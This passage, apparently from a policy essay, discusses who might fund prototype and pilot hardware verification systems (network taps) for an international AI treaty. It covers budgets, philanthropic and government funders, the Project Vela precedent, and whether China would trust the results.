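A funder could also pay for two competing tap designs, so that a fatal flaw in one wouldn't mean starting over. This could add as much as $60 million to the prototype budget. CORONA's managers accepted failures to save time, and funders of AI verification would likewise have to accept that one of the designs might fail.

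If a donor offered $300 million tomorrow, very few teams could use it. Cankaya lists the specialists the field needs, including FPGA engineers, cryptographers and experts in optical chips. Many work in other industries and would need time to learn the problem. It makes sense to start with the prototype budget and release the pilot money once the teams exist.

Cankaya's account of the same workshop describes a treaty-oriented verification community in mainland China as essentially nonexistent. American or British grants could double the number of Western engineers without producing any Chinese experts ready to examine their design. Mutual approval could then become the slowest stage, and a bigger budget for the device would not shorten it. Paying for joint workshops and for Chinese teams to build their own copies of the device might help, if both governments allowed it.

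### Who would pay before a treaty

Philanthropists are the most likely to fund prototypes because they already do. The budget of $60 million over two years is about what the Survival and Flourishing Fund would give to all AI work in that time, at the $29 million a year reported in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), so several large donors would have to contribute. Investors may pay for parts that companies want to buy, such as proof of where data is processed, but they have less reason to pay for protection against a hostile state that owns the building housing the hardware.

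A government would probably have to fund the pilot, because the pilot needs attackers as skilled as those of a major power. Project Vela shows that a government can fund verification technology without a treaty. Vela began four years before the 1963 test ban, although Fist and colleagues describe it as a project to verify that treaty. The United States wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without an agreement. Network taps can't provide such intelligence about a rival without an agreement, because the rival has to allow their installation. Better chip security and easier enforcement of export controls are weaker reasons to pay, but they may be enough to justify a DARPA programme.

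Milton suggests that Britain's AI Security Institute start by reviewing existing pilots and trying to disguise training as inference, which would need staff time but no grants. Later steps would include a grant round and joint experiments with other governments in 2027.

Who pays for verification also affects whether other countries believe the results. In the Center for Humane Technology interview, Janet Egan recalls that China left Australian lobsters to rot in its ports in 2020, officially because of trace metals. Australia announced that its own tests had found no problem, but this didn't settle the argument. China could likewise reject results from a verification system that only Americans had paid for and tested. It may be worth having several countries fund the pilot, even if one could easily afford it alone.

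AI companies will have a much stronger reason to pay if a shutdown looks likely. David (in Somerville) argues that having the tools closer to ready would make a treaty less costly. As a rough estimate of the savings, suppose the 200 large sites cost $2 trillion and last four years. Each day they all sat idle would then waste about $1.4 billion, so a system that let them reopen two days sooner would repay its one-off deployment cost. But if companies don't start paying until a shutdown looks likely, they will still have to wait years for the prototype, testing and approval.
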